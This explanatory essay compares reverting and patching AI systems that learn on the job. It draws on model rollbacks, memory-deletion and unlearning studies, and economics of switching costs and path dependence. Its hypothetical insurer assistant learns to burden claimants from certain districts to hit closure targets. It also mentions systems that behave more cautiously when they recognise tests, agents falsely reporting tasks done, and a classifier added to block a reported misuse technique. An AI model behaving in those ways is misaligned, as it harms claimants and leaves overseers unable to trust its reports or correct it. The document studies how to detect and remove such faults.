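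Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the suspension ended. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July, after about 18 days. The new classifier also blocks more of users' harmless requests during routine programming. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between Anthropic and the government "a fragile truce".

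### Length of use, objections and outcomes

| Case | Time in use | Main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's role-play, 2023 | Varied by user | Users, strongly | Return for earlier users after seven weeks |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Four days | Complaints about the update itself | Full reversion |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | 451 days as default | Users, strongly | Return for paying users within a week |
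| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | 641 days in total | Users, with more posts than in August | Retirement as planned |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026 | Limited internal use | None in public | Return with more training and monitoring |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Three days | Anthropic | Return with a stricter classifier |

The two GPT-4o cases of 2025 fit the predicted pattern well. OpenAI rolled back a four-day-old update with little trouble, but when it removed a model that people had relied on for more than a year, users protested and the company changed its plans.

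The model's age alone does not explain the 2026 retirement. GPT-4o had been in use for another six months and the protest was louder, yet OpenAI went ahead. By then most users had moved to other models. The deciding factor seems to have been how many people still depended on GPT-4o, and that number can fall as a system gets older. Each extra model also takes up computing capacity and staff time, which eWeek gives as a reason for retiring models that few people use. The insurer could likewise reduce its cost of reverting by moving some work to another system beforehand.

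A short time in use does not guarantee a reversion. Customers had had only three days to get used to Fable 5, but Anthropic still wanted to restore it as soon as possible because it had a new product to sell. It did so with a patch that satisfied the government. The length of use mattered less than the authority of the regulator, which could stop the model without bearing the customers' losses.

The cases also differ in which version people wanted. Users of Replika and GPT-4o asked for the older version back, whereas the insurer's staff would presumably want to keep the newer one. In both situations people defend the version they know, as one would expect from research on status quo bias. A company that reverts soon after an update may therefore please its users, because they are still used to the older version, but once they have adapted to the update, the same bias works against reverting.

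### What else could explain the outcomes

Attachment to a personality could explain the reactions to Replika and GPT-4o even if accumulated learning played no part. Replika's users objected when their companions became cold, and more #keep4o posts mentioned trust or style than a shared history of work. An insurance adjuster is unlikely to grow attached to an assistant that reads repair estimates. If attachment is the main cause, reverting a business system like this would meet less resistance than these cases suggest.

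GPT-5's launch may also have made GPT-4o look better. The new system included a router, which chose a model for each question without asking the user. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, puts the router at the centre of the protest. Some users in Lai's sample found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for their work. OpenAI restored the old model and also changed the new service, for example by raising usage limits and showing which model had answered. A smoother launch might have drawn fewer complaints, even from users who were just as accustomed to GPT-4o.

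The reason for each decision also matters. OpenAI reverted the April update because of a fault that users could see in their own conversations. It removed GPT-4o in August to make way for a successor, so users had no obvious danger to weigh against the loss. In the insurer's case, the people who rely on the assistant benefit from its speed while claimants suffer from its fault. Replika is closer to this than either OpenAI case, since adult subscribers lost a feature because of a risk to children. Luka gave the feature back to established users but not to new ones.

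### How far a few cases can count

Three of the six cases in the comparison involve GPT-4o. They are not independent, so counting them as separate confirmations would exaggerate the evidence. Users who had already lost GPT-4o once were ready to organise when OpenAI announced the model's retirement. OpenAI had also learned from the August withdrawal to give at least two weeks' notice.

All six cases are also known because they made news or a company chose to describe them. Withdrawals that nobody minded get little attention, so a collection of famous cases will make resistance look more common than it is. OpenAI retired GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o, but its announcement gave a special explanation only for GPT-4o. The other models had not been the default for as long, which is consistent with the argument. They also lacked GPT-4o's reputation for warmth,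 so the comparison cannot separate the effect of length of use from that of personality.

Few ChatGPT users protested publicly. The posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, about one for every 80,000 weekly users in April 2025, and each account posted almost ten times on average. Most people who miss a model never post about it, so the number of unhappy users is unknown. The protests were still enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision in August. Pressure on a firm's managers predicts its decisions better than the average user's opinion does.

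The cases give good evidence that people's habits and attachments can make a system harder to withdraw, and that companies respond to this. They give almost no evidence on whether a system that had itself learned for a year would be even harder to withdraw, because none of them involved such a system losing what it had learned. Cursor's models do learn from their users, but the company replaces them every few hours, so users have little time to get used to any one version.

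## How well does patching work?

A preference for patching is harmless if the patches work, but dangerous if they fail more often than reversions do or if their failures are harder to notice. Both risks depend on where the fault is, because that determines what engineers can change. The insurer could delete notes, rewrite the assistant's instructions, put a filter between the assistant and claimants, train the model further, or try to make it unlearn the habit.

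### Deleting a memory

An agent's memory fills up with derived copies of its notes, so deleting a bad note is not as easy a patch as it looks. When a new message arrives, the memory software looks up related notes, shows them to a language model along with the message, and saves what the model writes. New notes therefore draw on old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counted 967 notes that a model had written from a test conversation of 2,795 messages. Deleted text can also remain in unused parts of the database and in backups. Version 2.2.1 of mem0, a memory package for agents, writes the text of a deleted note into its history table.

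*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured what an agent can still recall after a deletion. The researchers gave an agent invented secrets, such as private codes, and had the software summarise its records. They then deleted the record that held the secret but left the summary. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the secret. When asked directly, the model Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of secrets and wording. The matched agent never did, so guessing cannot explain the result. In a separate test, the memory held each secret only in parts, with a public rule for joining them. Three models reassembled between 62 and 99% of the secrets, depending on the model and the set of cases.

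The summary in the main test was a word-for-word copy of the records, so these figures show what happens when a copy survives, not how often commercial systems leave one behind. Software can prevent this failure if it tracks which records each summary came from (its provenance). When Saleh and colleagues also removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted record, recovery fell to zero. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a similar system for chat messages, which deletes more thoroughly but makes the memory somewhat less useful. According to the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), how reliably deletions carry through to derived facts is still an open question.

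Tracking copies does not help when unrelated records imply the deleted fact. Suppose a user asks an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. A contract names the firm, a filing names its owner, and notes about a dinner identify her husband. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets of this kind into 15 long fictional conversations and tested five memory designs with four models. They measured recovery in two ways. In native recovery, the model answers a question about the secret using whatever the memory's own search finds. In residual recovery, the same model receives all the surviving evidence directly. The hidden-risk share is the part of residual recovery that an ordinary question misses:

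hidden-risk share = (residual − native) / residual.

In the design that stores and searches single messages, the models could answer 91–95% of the questions before any deletion. After the researchers deleted every statement of the secret and everything derived from it, native recovery fell to 57–60%, but residual recovery was still 96–99%. They then had a model choose ten more messages to delete from 20 found by the search. This cut native recovery to 8–11% and residual recovery to 41–46%, leaving a hidden-risk share of 76–82%. Someone who checked the patch by questioning the assistant would have concluded that it worked in about nine cases in ten, but the secret was gone in fewer than six in ten. Across all five designs, residual recovery after this clean-up was 39–76%.

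The main weakness was the search, which found only about half of the evidence for each secret. Deleting all 20 suggested messages helped little, but choosing ten messages to delete from 60 suggestions, instead of ten from 20, lowered residual recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 points. Better search tools should therefore make deletion work better. Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to leave a trail, so their figures are not estimates of how often ordinary deletions fail.

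The insurer's fault could survive in a similar way. If staff delete the note that recommends asking claimants in certain districts for more documents, the memory still holds hundreds of claims in which the assistant did this and the file closed quickly. An agent that imitates well-rated cases could relearn the habit from them. To check the patch, the insurer could test the assistant on pairs of claims that differ only in district and search the stored cases for the same pattern.

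Even a careful check can be scored incorrectly. In one set-up, Saleh and colleagues used a scoring program that looked for the answer in a different place from where the models had been told to put it. The program recorded no recoveries for two models, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases.

### Changing instructions and procedures

The insurer could add a standing rule that the assistant must ask every claimant for the same documents. Such a change takes effect at once, which is why OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions first in April 2025, while it prepared the rollback. But the assistant still has the learned habit, and the rule has to override it on every claim. An agent can also lose a rule when it summarises its working text. To know that the assistant was following the rule, the insurer would have to compare its document requests across districts for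 weeks, including on long and complicated claims.

Engineers can make more exact repairs to stored procedures, because each one is a separate piece of text or code with a defined purpose. *ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs its own procedures without changing the model's weights. For each step it can take, such as booking a hotel, the agent keeps a record of the inputs, the conditions that must hold first and the expected effects. When a step fails, the system estimates which record is responsible and asks a language model for a correction, such as a new condition that the travel dates are not blocked. The system scores the correction, checks it against fixed rules about what the agent may do, and tests it in up to eight isolated runs. If the correction passes, the system puts it into use and saves what it needs to undo it later.

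In one test, the researchers changed a booking service's interface so that a flight-booking step failed, then caused the same failure in six later tasks. Three other agents completed all six tasks but had to work around the failure each time. ANNEAL repaired the record after the first failure and did not run into it again. In a similar shopping test, two other agents hit the original fault in 72% and 83% of later orders, while ANNEAL hit it in none. Counting finished tasks would not have shown most of this difference, so a repair should be judged by whether the original failure comes back.

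The repairs did no measurable damage elsewhere, with valid requests succeeding 30 times out of 30 both before and after. However, each repair covers only one step, and a similar step with differently named fields needs its own repair. When a repair would have changed how the agent proved its identity to the ordering service, ANNEAL's safeguards referred it to a human every time, and all six tasks failed. With the safeguards off, ANNEAL made the repair during the first task and completed all six.

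Hakim and colleagues injected these faults themselves, and each one produced an error. The insurer's assistant received no error when it asked for unnecessary documents, and it was doing well by its managers' measure. ANNEAL is therefore good evidence that patching fixes faults that interrupt the work, but much weaker evidence that it fixes faults that make the work look better.

### Adding an outside filter

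A filter, such as the classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5, checks what goes into or comes out of a system and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Engineers can add a filter without knowing where the fault is, but they have to describe the unwanted behaviour well enough for the filter to detect it.

To judge a filter, the insurer needs to know what share of unfair requests it misses and what share of legitimate ones it blocks. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 document requests a month, of which 500 are unfair. A filter that catches 99% of the unfair requests lets five through. If it also blocks 2% of the legitimate ones, it delays 190 of them. The insurer would have to keep measuring, because an assistant whose managers still reward quick closures could learn to discourage claimants in ways the filter does not check, such as sending confusing letters.

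Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stopped an agent from saving a deleted secret again. It blocked every exact copy, but the agent could still reveal the secret from a summary that had not been deleted. By design, the filter also let through any version that differed from the original, even by one capital letter.

### Training the model further

When the fault is in the weights, engineers can train the model on examples of the right behaviour, or on pairs of better and worse answers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides strong evidence that this works. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and social bias. Social bias, defined in the paper as letting a person's demographic group influence what the model writes, is the closest of the ten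 to the insurer's fault.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five tests. The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

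A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed across the tests, which is zero if the score on even one test doesn't improve. The researchers disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In conversations with an automated auditor, the trained models did better on almost every failure. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, although the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing the results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes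 an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards).

When the agents trained against a single test, they improved on that test but not on others. An insurer could make the same mistake by correcting the assistant only on the claims its auditor had flagged. The assistant might learn to handle those claims well without changing how it handles the rest.

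On Anthropic's research blog, the study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The results justify "reliably" only for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Most of the experiments used models with two to seven billion weights, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. An assistant that learns on the job by updating its weights would go through such training. The insurer therefore cannot work out from ten successes out of ten how likely its own patch is to fail.

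Training against one fault can also cause another. Chen and colleagues cite work on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request but can strengthen bad tendencies the model already has. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that even a successful correction of a single fact can damage unrelated abilities. To limit such effects, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the best attempt used only 2,400 training examples and scored 65% in the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

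### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge or behaviour. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the unwanted examples, making the model less likely to reproduce them. Another trains the model to answer "I don't know". Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples, so researchers compare it with a model retrained without them.

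Models that have been made to forget something often pass tests at first, then regain the knowledge when trained on something else. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies cases in which the new training data are harmless and contain none of the forgotten content. It attributes much of the effect to similar sentence structure in the new data and the forgotten content. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical research articles and recovered some of it after training on general-purpose text. In its own tests, every harmless dataset partly reversed the unlearning, and those that overlapped more with the forgotten material reversed more of it.

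*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests one explanation. Unlearning makes a model less likely to give answers containing the targeted knowledge but may leave intact the structure that produces those answers, so later training can bring them back. The theory covers knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, as it would on the job, but not knowledge from its original training.

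Newer methods do better. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearned models more harshly by training them again on the forgotten material. Models treated with older methods, including gradient ascent, relearned it quickly. Models treated with the paper's own method, DareU, resisted relearning for longer, though not as well as models retrained without the material.

The owner of a frozen model can avoid accidental relearning by not training it again, but an assistant that learns by updating its weights is trained continually. The insurer's assistant would train on claims much like the ones it learned the fault from, so an unlearned habit might return months after the patch had passed its tests. This is an inference, since most of these experiments concern facts, and habits may behave differently.

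The insurer could test for this. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of numerical models of linked facts, gives the unlearned model and a retrained one the same further training and compares how much each recovers. The insurer could do the same with the patched December copy and the April copy, which never learned the habit. If the December copy starts discriminating again after a month of practice claims and the April copy does not, the patch only hid the fault.

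### Why a patch needs a diagnosis

An engineer who deletes a note assumes that the fault is in the notes. If the habit is also in the weights, the patch will fail even if the engineer deletes every relevant note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that harm from a system that learns in use may come from its original training, from what it learned later, or from the interaction between the two.

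Engineers can revert a system without diagnosing the fault, as long as they have an old copy that passes a test for it. Going back to the April copy also removes any other fault that arose after April, including those nobody has discovered, whereas a patch corrects only what engineers were looking for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which needs a test to improve against and so can't address a failure too new or too rare for anyone to have built one.

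A wrong diagnosis can also go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems catch, leading developers to believe wrongly that they have succeeded. The risk is greatest for work that is hard to check. The insurer can easily count document requests, so it is in a better position than a developer trying to correct a model's values. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that systems that keep learning may also come to recognise formal tests and behave more cautiously in them. It suggests checking whether the model's internal mechanisms for safe behaviour are still there, although current methods for finding them assume that the model does not change.

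### When patches accumulate

Suppose the insurer patches 20 faults over two years. Any new patch could undo an earlier one, so engineers should repeat all the earlier tests each time. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 tests instead of 20. If each of the 190 pairs of patches had an independent 2% chance of the later patch undoing the earlier one, the chance that all 20 still worked would be 0.98^190, or about 2%. When a test fails, the cause may be a combination of patches that are harmless separately, as with the changes behind GPT-4o's sycophantic update.

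The 2% figure is invented, and there is little evidence here on real rates. ANNEAL keeps a record of its repairs to detect conflicts, and Hakim and colleagues found no loss after two or three repairs to different steps. That is a much smaller and simpler case than 20 patches spread across notes, instructions, filters and weights. Fixing several faults in one round of training may avoid some of these problems. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, and reduced all ten failures together. They could do this because they had tests for all ten from the start, whereas a firm discovers its faults one at a time. Its assistant also keeps learning between patches, so old test results become less reliable even when nobody deliberately changes it.

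### How reversion can fail

Reverting to an old version removes the patches made since, so the faults they corrected return. If the insurer has fixed ten other problems since April, it has to apply those ten patches to the April copy, which nobody has tested with them. Reverting then loses some of its advantage over patching, because the old test results no longer apply to the system being put back into use.

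Restoring an old memory can also bring back deleted information. If a claimant asked the insurer in August to erase her medical details, the April memory still contains them. European data protection law recognises a right to erasure, so the insurer would have to repeat such deletions each time it restored an old memory. Ding and colleagues warn that stored credentials can go on granting access after the user meant it to end, and a restored memory could revive a withdrawn permission. They also list rollback as a new target for attackers. An attacker might try to trigger a return to a version with a known weakness.

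The old version may no longer work with the outside services it depends on. ANNEAL's faults came from changes in those services, so an earlier copy of the agent would presumably fail too, and reverting would also delete the repair. If a field in the insurer's claims software has been renamed since April, the April assistant will use the old name. The error may stop the work at once, or go unnoticed if the assistant reports the task as done, as agents with out-of-date experience usually did.

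Reverting can leave other causes of the fault in place besides the managers' targets. In the conversations that Zhang and colleagues wrote, most of the evidence for a secret came before anyone stated it, so restoring the memory to the day before the statement would have kept much of that evidence. The April assistant may likewise already have the cases that led to its habit in May.

The insurer can predict many of these failures if it keeps a log of its patches, deletions and software changes since April, because the log lists most of what reverting will undo. The log can't help it find out whether an unlearned habit is still latent in the model's weights.

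## How does this compare with switching costs and institutional inertia?

People kept inferior suppliers, standards and procedures long before they used AI systems. Economists explain much of this by switching costs, and sociologists and political scientists by how organisations and rules resist change. Their evidence covers decades, but hardly any firm has yet had to revert an AI system after a year of learning on the job.

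### What a switching cost is

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say that a buyer faces a switching cost after making an investment that suits only the current seller and that the buyer would have to repeat with a new one. The investment may be in equipment, setting up a relationship or learning to use the product. It can also be psychological, because people come to prefer what they have chosen. The reversion cost fits this definition fairly well, because adjusters would have to repeat the corrections they have made since April.

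Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional costs. Someone who has learned a second word processor still knows the first and can return to it freely, while someone who switches equipment rental companies pays for every switch. The adjusters already know how to work with the April copy, so going back should be fairly easy for them once they have recovered old habits such as checking repair estimates. But the April copy lacks what the assistant learned in later months. If the insurer also keeps the December copy, the insurer can return to it later and teach it only what it missed in between.

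Some switching costs are not costs to society. A traveller who changes airline loses frequent-flyer points, but the old airline saves what the traveller loses. Similarly, a penalty that a supplier pays its client for interrupting the service during a reversion only transfers money between them, whereas two weeks of reteaching use up two weeks of work.

### Low prices first, high prices later

In the simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's survey, two identical suppliers compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit to a later price. Serving the customer costs a supplier c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing supplier costs the customer s. In the second period the rival will not charge less than c₂, so the current supplier can charge almost c₂ + s without losing the customer. Both suppliers foresee this extra profit and bid the first price down to c₁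 − s. Over the two periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same total as if switching were free.

After a year, moving to a rival's assistant that starts from nothing and learns equally fast would cost the insurer €519,000. If the supplier spends €700,000 fulfilling each of two successive contracts, the model predicts a price of €181,000 for the first and €1,219,000 for the second.

Real markets seldom balance so neatly. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) explains that in most models switching costs raise profits and reduce welfare, because suppliers concentrate on their own customers and compete less for everyone else's. Klemperer adds that there is little convincing evidence from actual markets, although a few laboratory experiments support this conclusion. The pricing pattern also distorts what people buy. If a printer sells below cost and its ink is expensive, customers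 buy too good a printer and then print too little. A supplier that has to charge old and new customers the same price must choose between a low price that attracts new customers and a high one that profits from existing ones. Klemperer's *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (1995) examines how the threat of new competitors and changes in interest rates affect that choice.

The model implies that the supplier can end up bearing the cost when the insurer reverts. Suppose the insurer reverts to the April copy just before the second contract. The assistant is then worth only €292,000 more to the insurer than a rival's fresh one, so the most that the supplier can add to its price falls by €227,000, which is exactly the reversion cost. A supplier that had planned to charge as much as it could would bear the whole loss, and the insurer would be no worse off. If the two had already fixed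 the price for the coming years, the insurer would bear the loss instead. Farrell and Klemperer point out more generally that the party who seems to pay for a switch may not be the one who bears the cost after prices adjust.

In practice the insurer and the supplier will probably share the loss, which gives the supplier its own reason to recommend a patch. The insurer should keep this in mind when the supplier tells it how well the patch works.

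### A measurement from health insurance

Researchers usually infer switching costs from how rarely people switch. Farrell and Klemperer report one study in which households that changed their brand of breakfast cereal behaved as if the change had cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Another study put the cost of moving a Norwegian bank loan at about 4% of the loan. Switching cereals requires no relearning, so the first figure probably reflects habit and taste. Such estimates don't show how much of the loyalty is inertia and how much is liking the product.

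Handel (2014), in *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, separated inertia from differences in taste using six years of records on about 8,000 employees of a large American firm. In the middle of that period, the firm replaced most of its health plans and made everyone choose again. In the following years, employees stayed in their plan unless they asked to change, even though premiums shifted a great deal. At one point the more comprehensive coverage became $2,000 more expensive relative to the alternatives. Employees who joined that year were much less likely to have it than those who had joined a year earlier, many of whom were already enrolled and did nothing. Each group had about 1,500 members, and the two were almost identical in age, income and similar characteristics, so different tastes are an unlikely explanation. Handel estimated that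 inertia cost the average employee $2,032 a year.

The insurer could borrow this design by showing unlabelled work from the April and December copies to adjusters hired last week and to adjusters who have used the assistant all year. The new staff have no habits that suit either version, so their preference would mostly reflect the quality of the work. A stronger preference for December among the experienced staff would suggest habit, although they may also notice strengths that newcomers miss.

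Handel also found that less inertia can leave people worse off. He calculated that reducing it by three quarters would lower welfare by 8% of the average premium. Healthy employees would leave the comprehensive plan, its premium would rise, and more people would leave. This happens because insurers' costs depend on their customers' health, so it does not apply to a firm that reverts its own assistant. Something similar could happen to a shared model that learns from many clients, if the clients whose corrections were most useful left for private versions and the shared model got worse.

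### Taking memories to a rival

Activant Capital's *The Last AI Switching Cost* (2026) calls an AI system's accumulated memory one of the last real switching costs in business software. Activant argues that a firm can export its records and rebuild its dashboards within weeks, but cannot as easily move the record of how it interprets its own figures. It expects the advantage to pass from suppliers to customers if customers keep that record in databases they own. This is an investment firm's opinion of where profits will lie.

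Moving an AI assistant's memory used to be awkward even for one person. Lynch Insights' *The Cost of Switching* describes an attempt to move a ChatGPT history to another assistant. The export was a web page of more than 100 megabytes with the conversations buried in its code. Claude had no import function at the time, and the files were too large for Google's Gemini.

Suppliers have since made switching easier. Intelligibberish's *Google Fires Back in AI Chatbot Portability War With Memory Import Tool* (2026) reports that on 26 March Google began letting people bring chat histories and preferences into Gemini, three weeks after Anthropic released a similar feature for Claude. Anthropic's version was simply a prompt that users paste into their old assistant, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted. It asks for every stored memory, including standing instructions and corrections the user has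 made, in the user's own words where possible. The user then copies the answer into Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* now also covers exporting from Claude, and mentions backup as a reason to do so.

The method moves only what the old assistant can put into words. The user asks the assistant to confirm that its list is complete but has no independent way to check. PebbleFlow's *Why Your AI Chatbot's Memory Belongs on Your Device* (2026), a vendor's article, describes what people can take with them as at best a partial copy. If the insurer moved its assistant's lessons this way, it would keep a written note about asking certain districts for more documents, but it would probably lose any habits, or knowledge about repair firms, that had never been written down.

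The race to offer these import tools suggests that suppliers believe memory keeps customers from leaving. It does not show how strong this effect is, because a company that wants its rivals' customers would offer an import tool even if only a few people needed one.

### Moving back in time with the same supplier

Economists have mostly studied the costs of switching between firms. Farrell and Klemperer mention that customers can also face switching costs among one firm's own products, as IBM's did until it introduced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same software. Reverting an AI system is a switch of this kind, and it is easier than changing supplier in some respects and harder in others.

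The insurer has already used the April copy, so it knows roughly how well that copy works. It also has no contract to negotiate and can expect the old notes to be in the right format. A customer who tries a new supplier has none of these advantages.

But a new supplier may offer something better, while the April copy is just a less experienced version of the system the insurer already has, and its only advantage is that it lacks the fault. Customers can also choose a convenient time to switch, such as the end of a contract, whereas the need to revert arises whenever an auditor finds something wrong.

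Competition partly offsets switching costs because rivals will help pay for the move, as when banks offer gifts to people who open an account. Nobody earns new revenue when an insurer goes back to an April copy of its AI system, so nobody has a commercial reason to help pay for it. A firm that is reluctant to revert will therefore stay reluctant unless a regulator, a court or its own managers intervene.

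### Why early choices persist

A choice can also last because other things come to depend on it. This is usually called path dependence. Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a survey for economic historians, defines it as outcomes depending on earlier outcomes and not only on present conditions. Its main example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The British engineer George Stephenson used 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from the coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes still use it, although engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge.

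Paul David, who popularized the idea in a 1985 article about the QWERTY keyboard, named three conditions for this kind of persistence. The parts of a system have to fit one another, a common method becomes more useful as more people use it, and people have made investments they cannot easily undo. None of the original track or rolling stock survives, but the replacements for each had to fit the other, so the gauge outlasted both. An AI assistant could preserve a habit in the same way. The insurer might replace the model one year, the claims software the next and the written procedures after that, each time choosing something that works with the rest. After ten years every part would be new, and the assistant might still ask some districts for more documents.

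*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed that people who each choose sensibly can reach a poor result together. Puffert reproduces a 1989 version of Arthur's model. Each user of technique A gets a benefit of 10, plus 1 for every ten earlier users. Technique B starts at 4 but adds 3 for every ten earlier users. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone after, because B never gains the users it needs to improve. If benefits rise evenly, 100 users get a total of 1,495 from A, when they could have had 1,885 from B.

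A single firm can trap itself this way with a system that learns. Suppose the insurer could start a fresh assistant in January with better targets, and that its learning would eventually be worth €120,000 a month instead of €100,000. Both assistants learn at the same pace, but the old one is a year ahead. Over the next two years, the insurer would earn about €147,000 more by keeping the old one, and the fresh one would overtake it in total earnings only after about 32 months. Managers who look two years ahead will keep the old one. A year later, the same comparison favours the old assistant by €216,000, so switching is harder to justify even though it would still earn more in the long run.

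Nuclear power is a closer parallel than railways. In research that Puffert summarises, Robin Cowan argued that the light-water reactor, a design adapted from submarines, was rushed into civilian use during the Cold War because demonstrating peaceful uses of nuclear technology mattered more politically than finding the most efficient method. Engineers then gained so much experience with the design that it remained the rational choice for new plants. Other designs might have proved better with equal development, but they never received it, so nobody can be sure. Similarly, if the insurer never restarted its assistant, it couldn't be sure whether a restarted one would have turned out better.

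### Is lock-in a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that such stories show the inefficiency people see in them. In their view, an outcome is meaningfully inefficient only if someone could have improved on it at a cost below the benefit. They divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first, history determined the outcome but nothing was lost. In the second, people can imagine a better outcome, but they could not have foreseen it or could not reach it at a reasonable cost. Only the third involves an avoidable or correctable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis said that nobody had demonstrated a case. They expect people who see a better option to profit from it. For example, the owner of technique B could sell it below cost to the first users and recover the money later.

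Liebowitz and Margolis made their case most thoroughly against David's QWERTY article. The experiments showing a dramatic advantage for the Dvorak keyboard turned out to be dubious, and the studies they preferred put the advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert cites a newer estimate of about 10% from the design researcher Donald Norman, but accepts that retraining typists would still cost more than it gained. Klemperer is less persuaded. He thinks the market never properly tested whether early typists should have waited for a better keyboard, and he says that people who doubt such effects matter much in general are probably in the minority.

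Their objection applies directly to reversion. The fact that a firm keeps patching an old assistant, or never restarts one, is not evidence that the firm is making a mistake. Anyone who claims the firm should have reverted has to name the alternative and show that it would have cost less than it saved.

The insurer's December decision passes this test on the figures already given. Once the claimants' losses are included, reverting would cost €227,000 and patching €320,000, so reverting would save €93,000 overall. In principle, the claimants could pay the insurer the €57,000 it would need to change its decision. But there may be thousands of them, and most do not know that anything happened. If finding and organising them cost more than €93,000, Liebowitz and Margolis would classify even this outcome as second-degree, and so not a failure, unless a cheaper remedy existed, such as a rule that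 makes the insurer pay for the harm.

The best evidence that such remedies matter comes from British coal wagons. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons, mostly owned by collieries and other users. The historian Peter Scott calculated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society. But the law required the railways to carry the old wagons or pay their owners generous compensation, and the savings would come only after most of the old wagons were gone. Replacement began when the state nationalized the railways and coal mines after the Second World War. An earlier historian had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found few customers who benefited. Puffert leaves open whether the case meets Liebowitz and Margolis's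 strict test, because Scott did not count what it would have cost to change the law sooner.

The losses in this case lasted for decades partly because the compensation rules made scrapping the wagons more expensive for the railways than for society. The insurer's incentives are distorted differently because it would pay the whole cost of reverting, while claimants would get half the benefit.

### Why reliable organisations resist change

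Economists tend to ask what a change would cost, while the sociologist Michael Hannan and his colleague John Freeman asked which organisations survive. They argued in 1984 that customers, investors and courts favour organisations that deliver consistent quality and can account for what they did. To do this, an organisation needs routines and roles that it can reproduce every day, and these make it slow to change. Organisations that resist changes to their core features are therefore more likely to survive, and an industry changes mostly because new organisations replace old ones.

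In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved that, under their assumptions, the median level of inertia in a closed population of organisations rises over time. This can happen without any organisation becoming more rigid, because the flexible ones can fail more often. The effect is stronger when an organisation's parts depend on one another in complicated ways and when people cannot see those connections. Managers then underestimate how long a reorganisation will take, and start changes that do more harm than good.

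An AI system does not have to trade reliability against ease of change as an organisation does. The April copy will reproduce its April behaviour as exactly as the December copy reproduces its own, so the insurer can switch between them without the confusion of a half-finished reorganisation. Hidden connections make patching the system risky, much like reorganising a company, but engineers can revert it without understanding those connections, so in this respect opacity is a reason to revert rather than patch.

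The theory applies better to the firms than to their systems. If clients leave suppliers that interrupt their service, suppliers that revert readily will lose business to those that patch. After some years, most surviving suppliers may be ones that patch, even if no manager ever chose this as a policy. The competitive pressure that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe would have the same result.

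Reversal is probably hardest in politics. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that increasing returns are especially strong there. People can use the power they gain under one set of rules to protect those rules, and those who write the rules often deliberately make them hard to change so that opponents cannot undo them after the next election. Voters who dislike the result also cannot switch to a rival supplier, as customers in a market might.

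### AI systems and institutions, point by point

| | Human institution | AI system that learns on the job |
|---|---|---|
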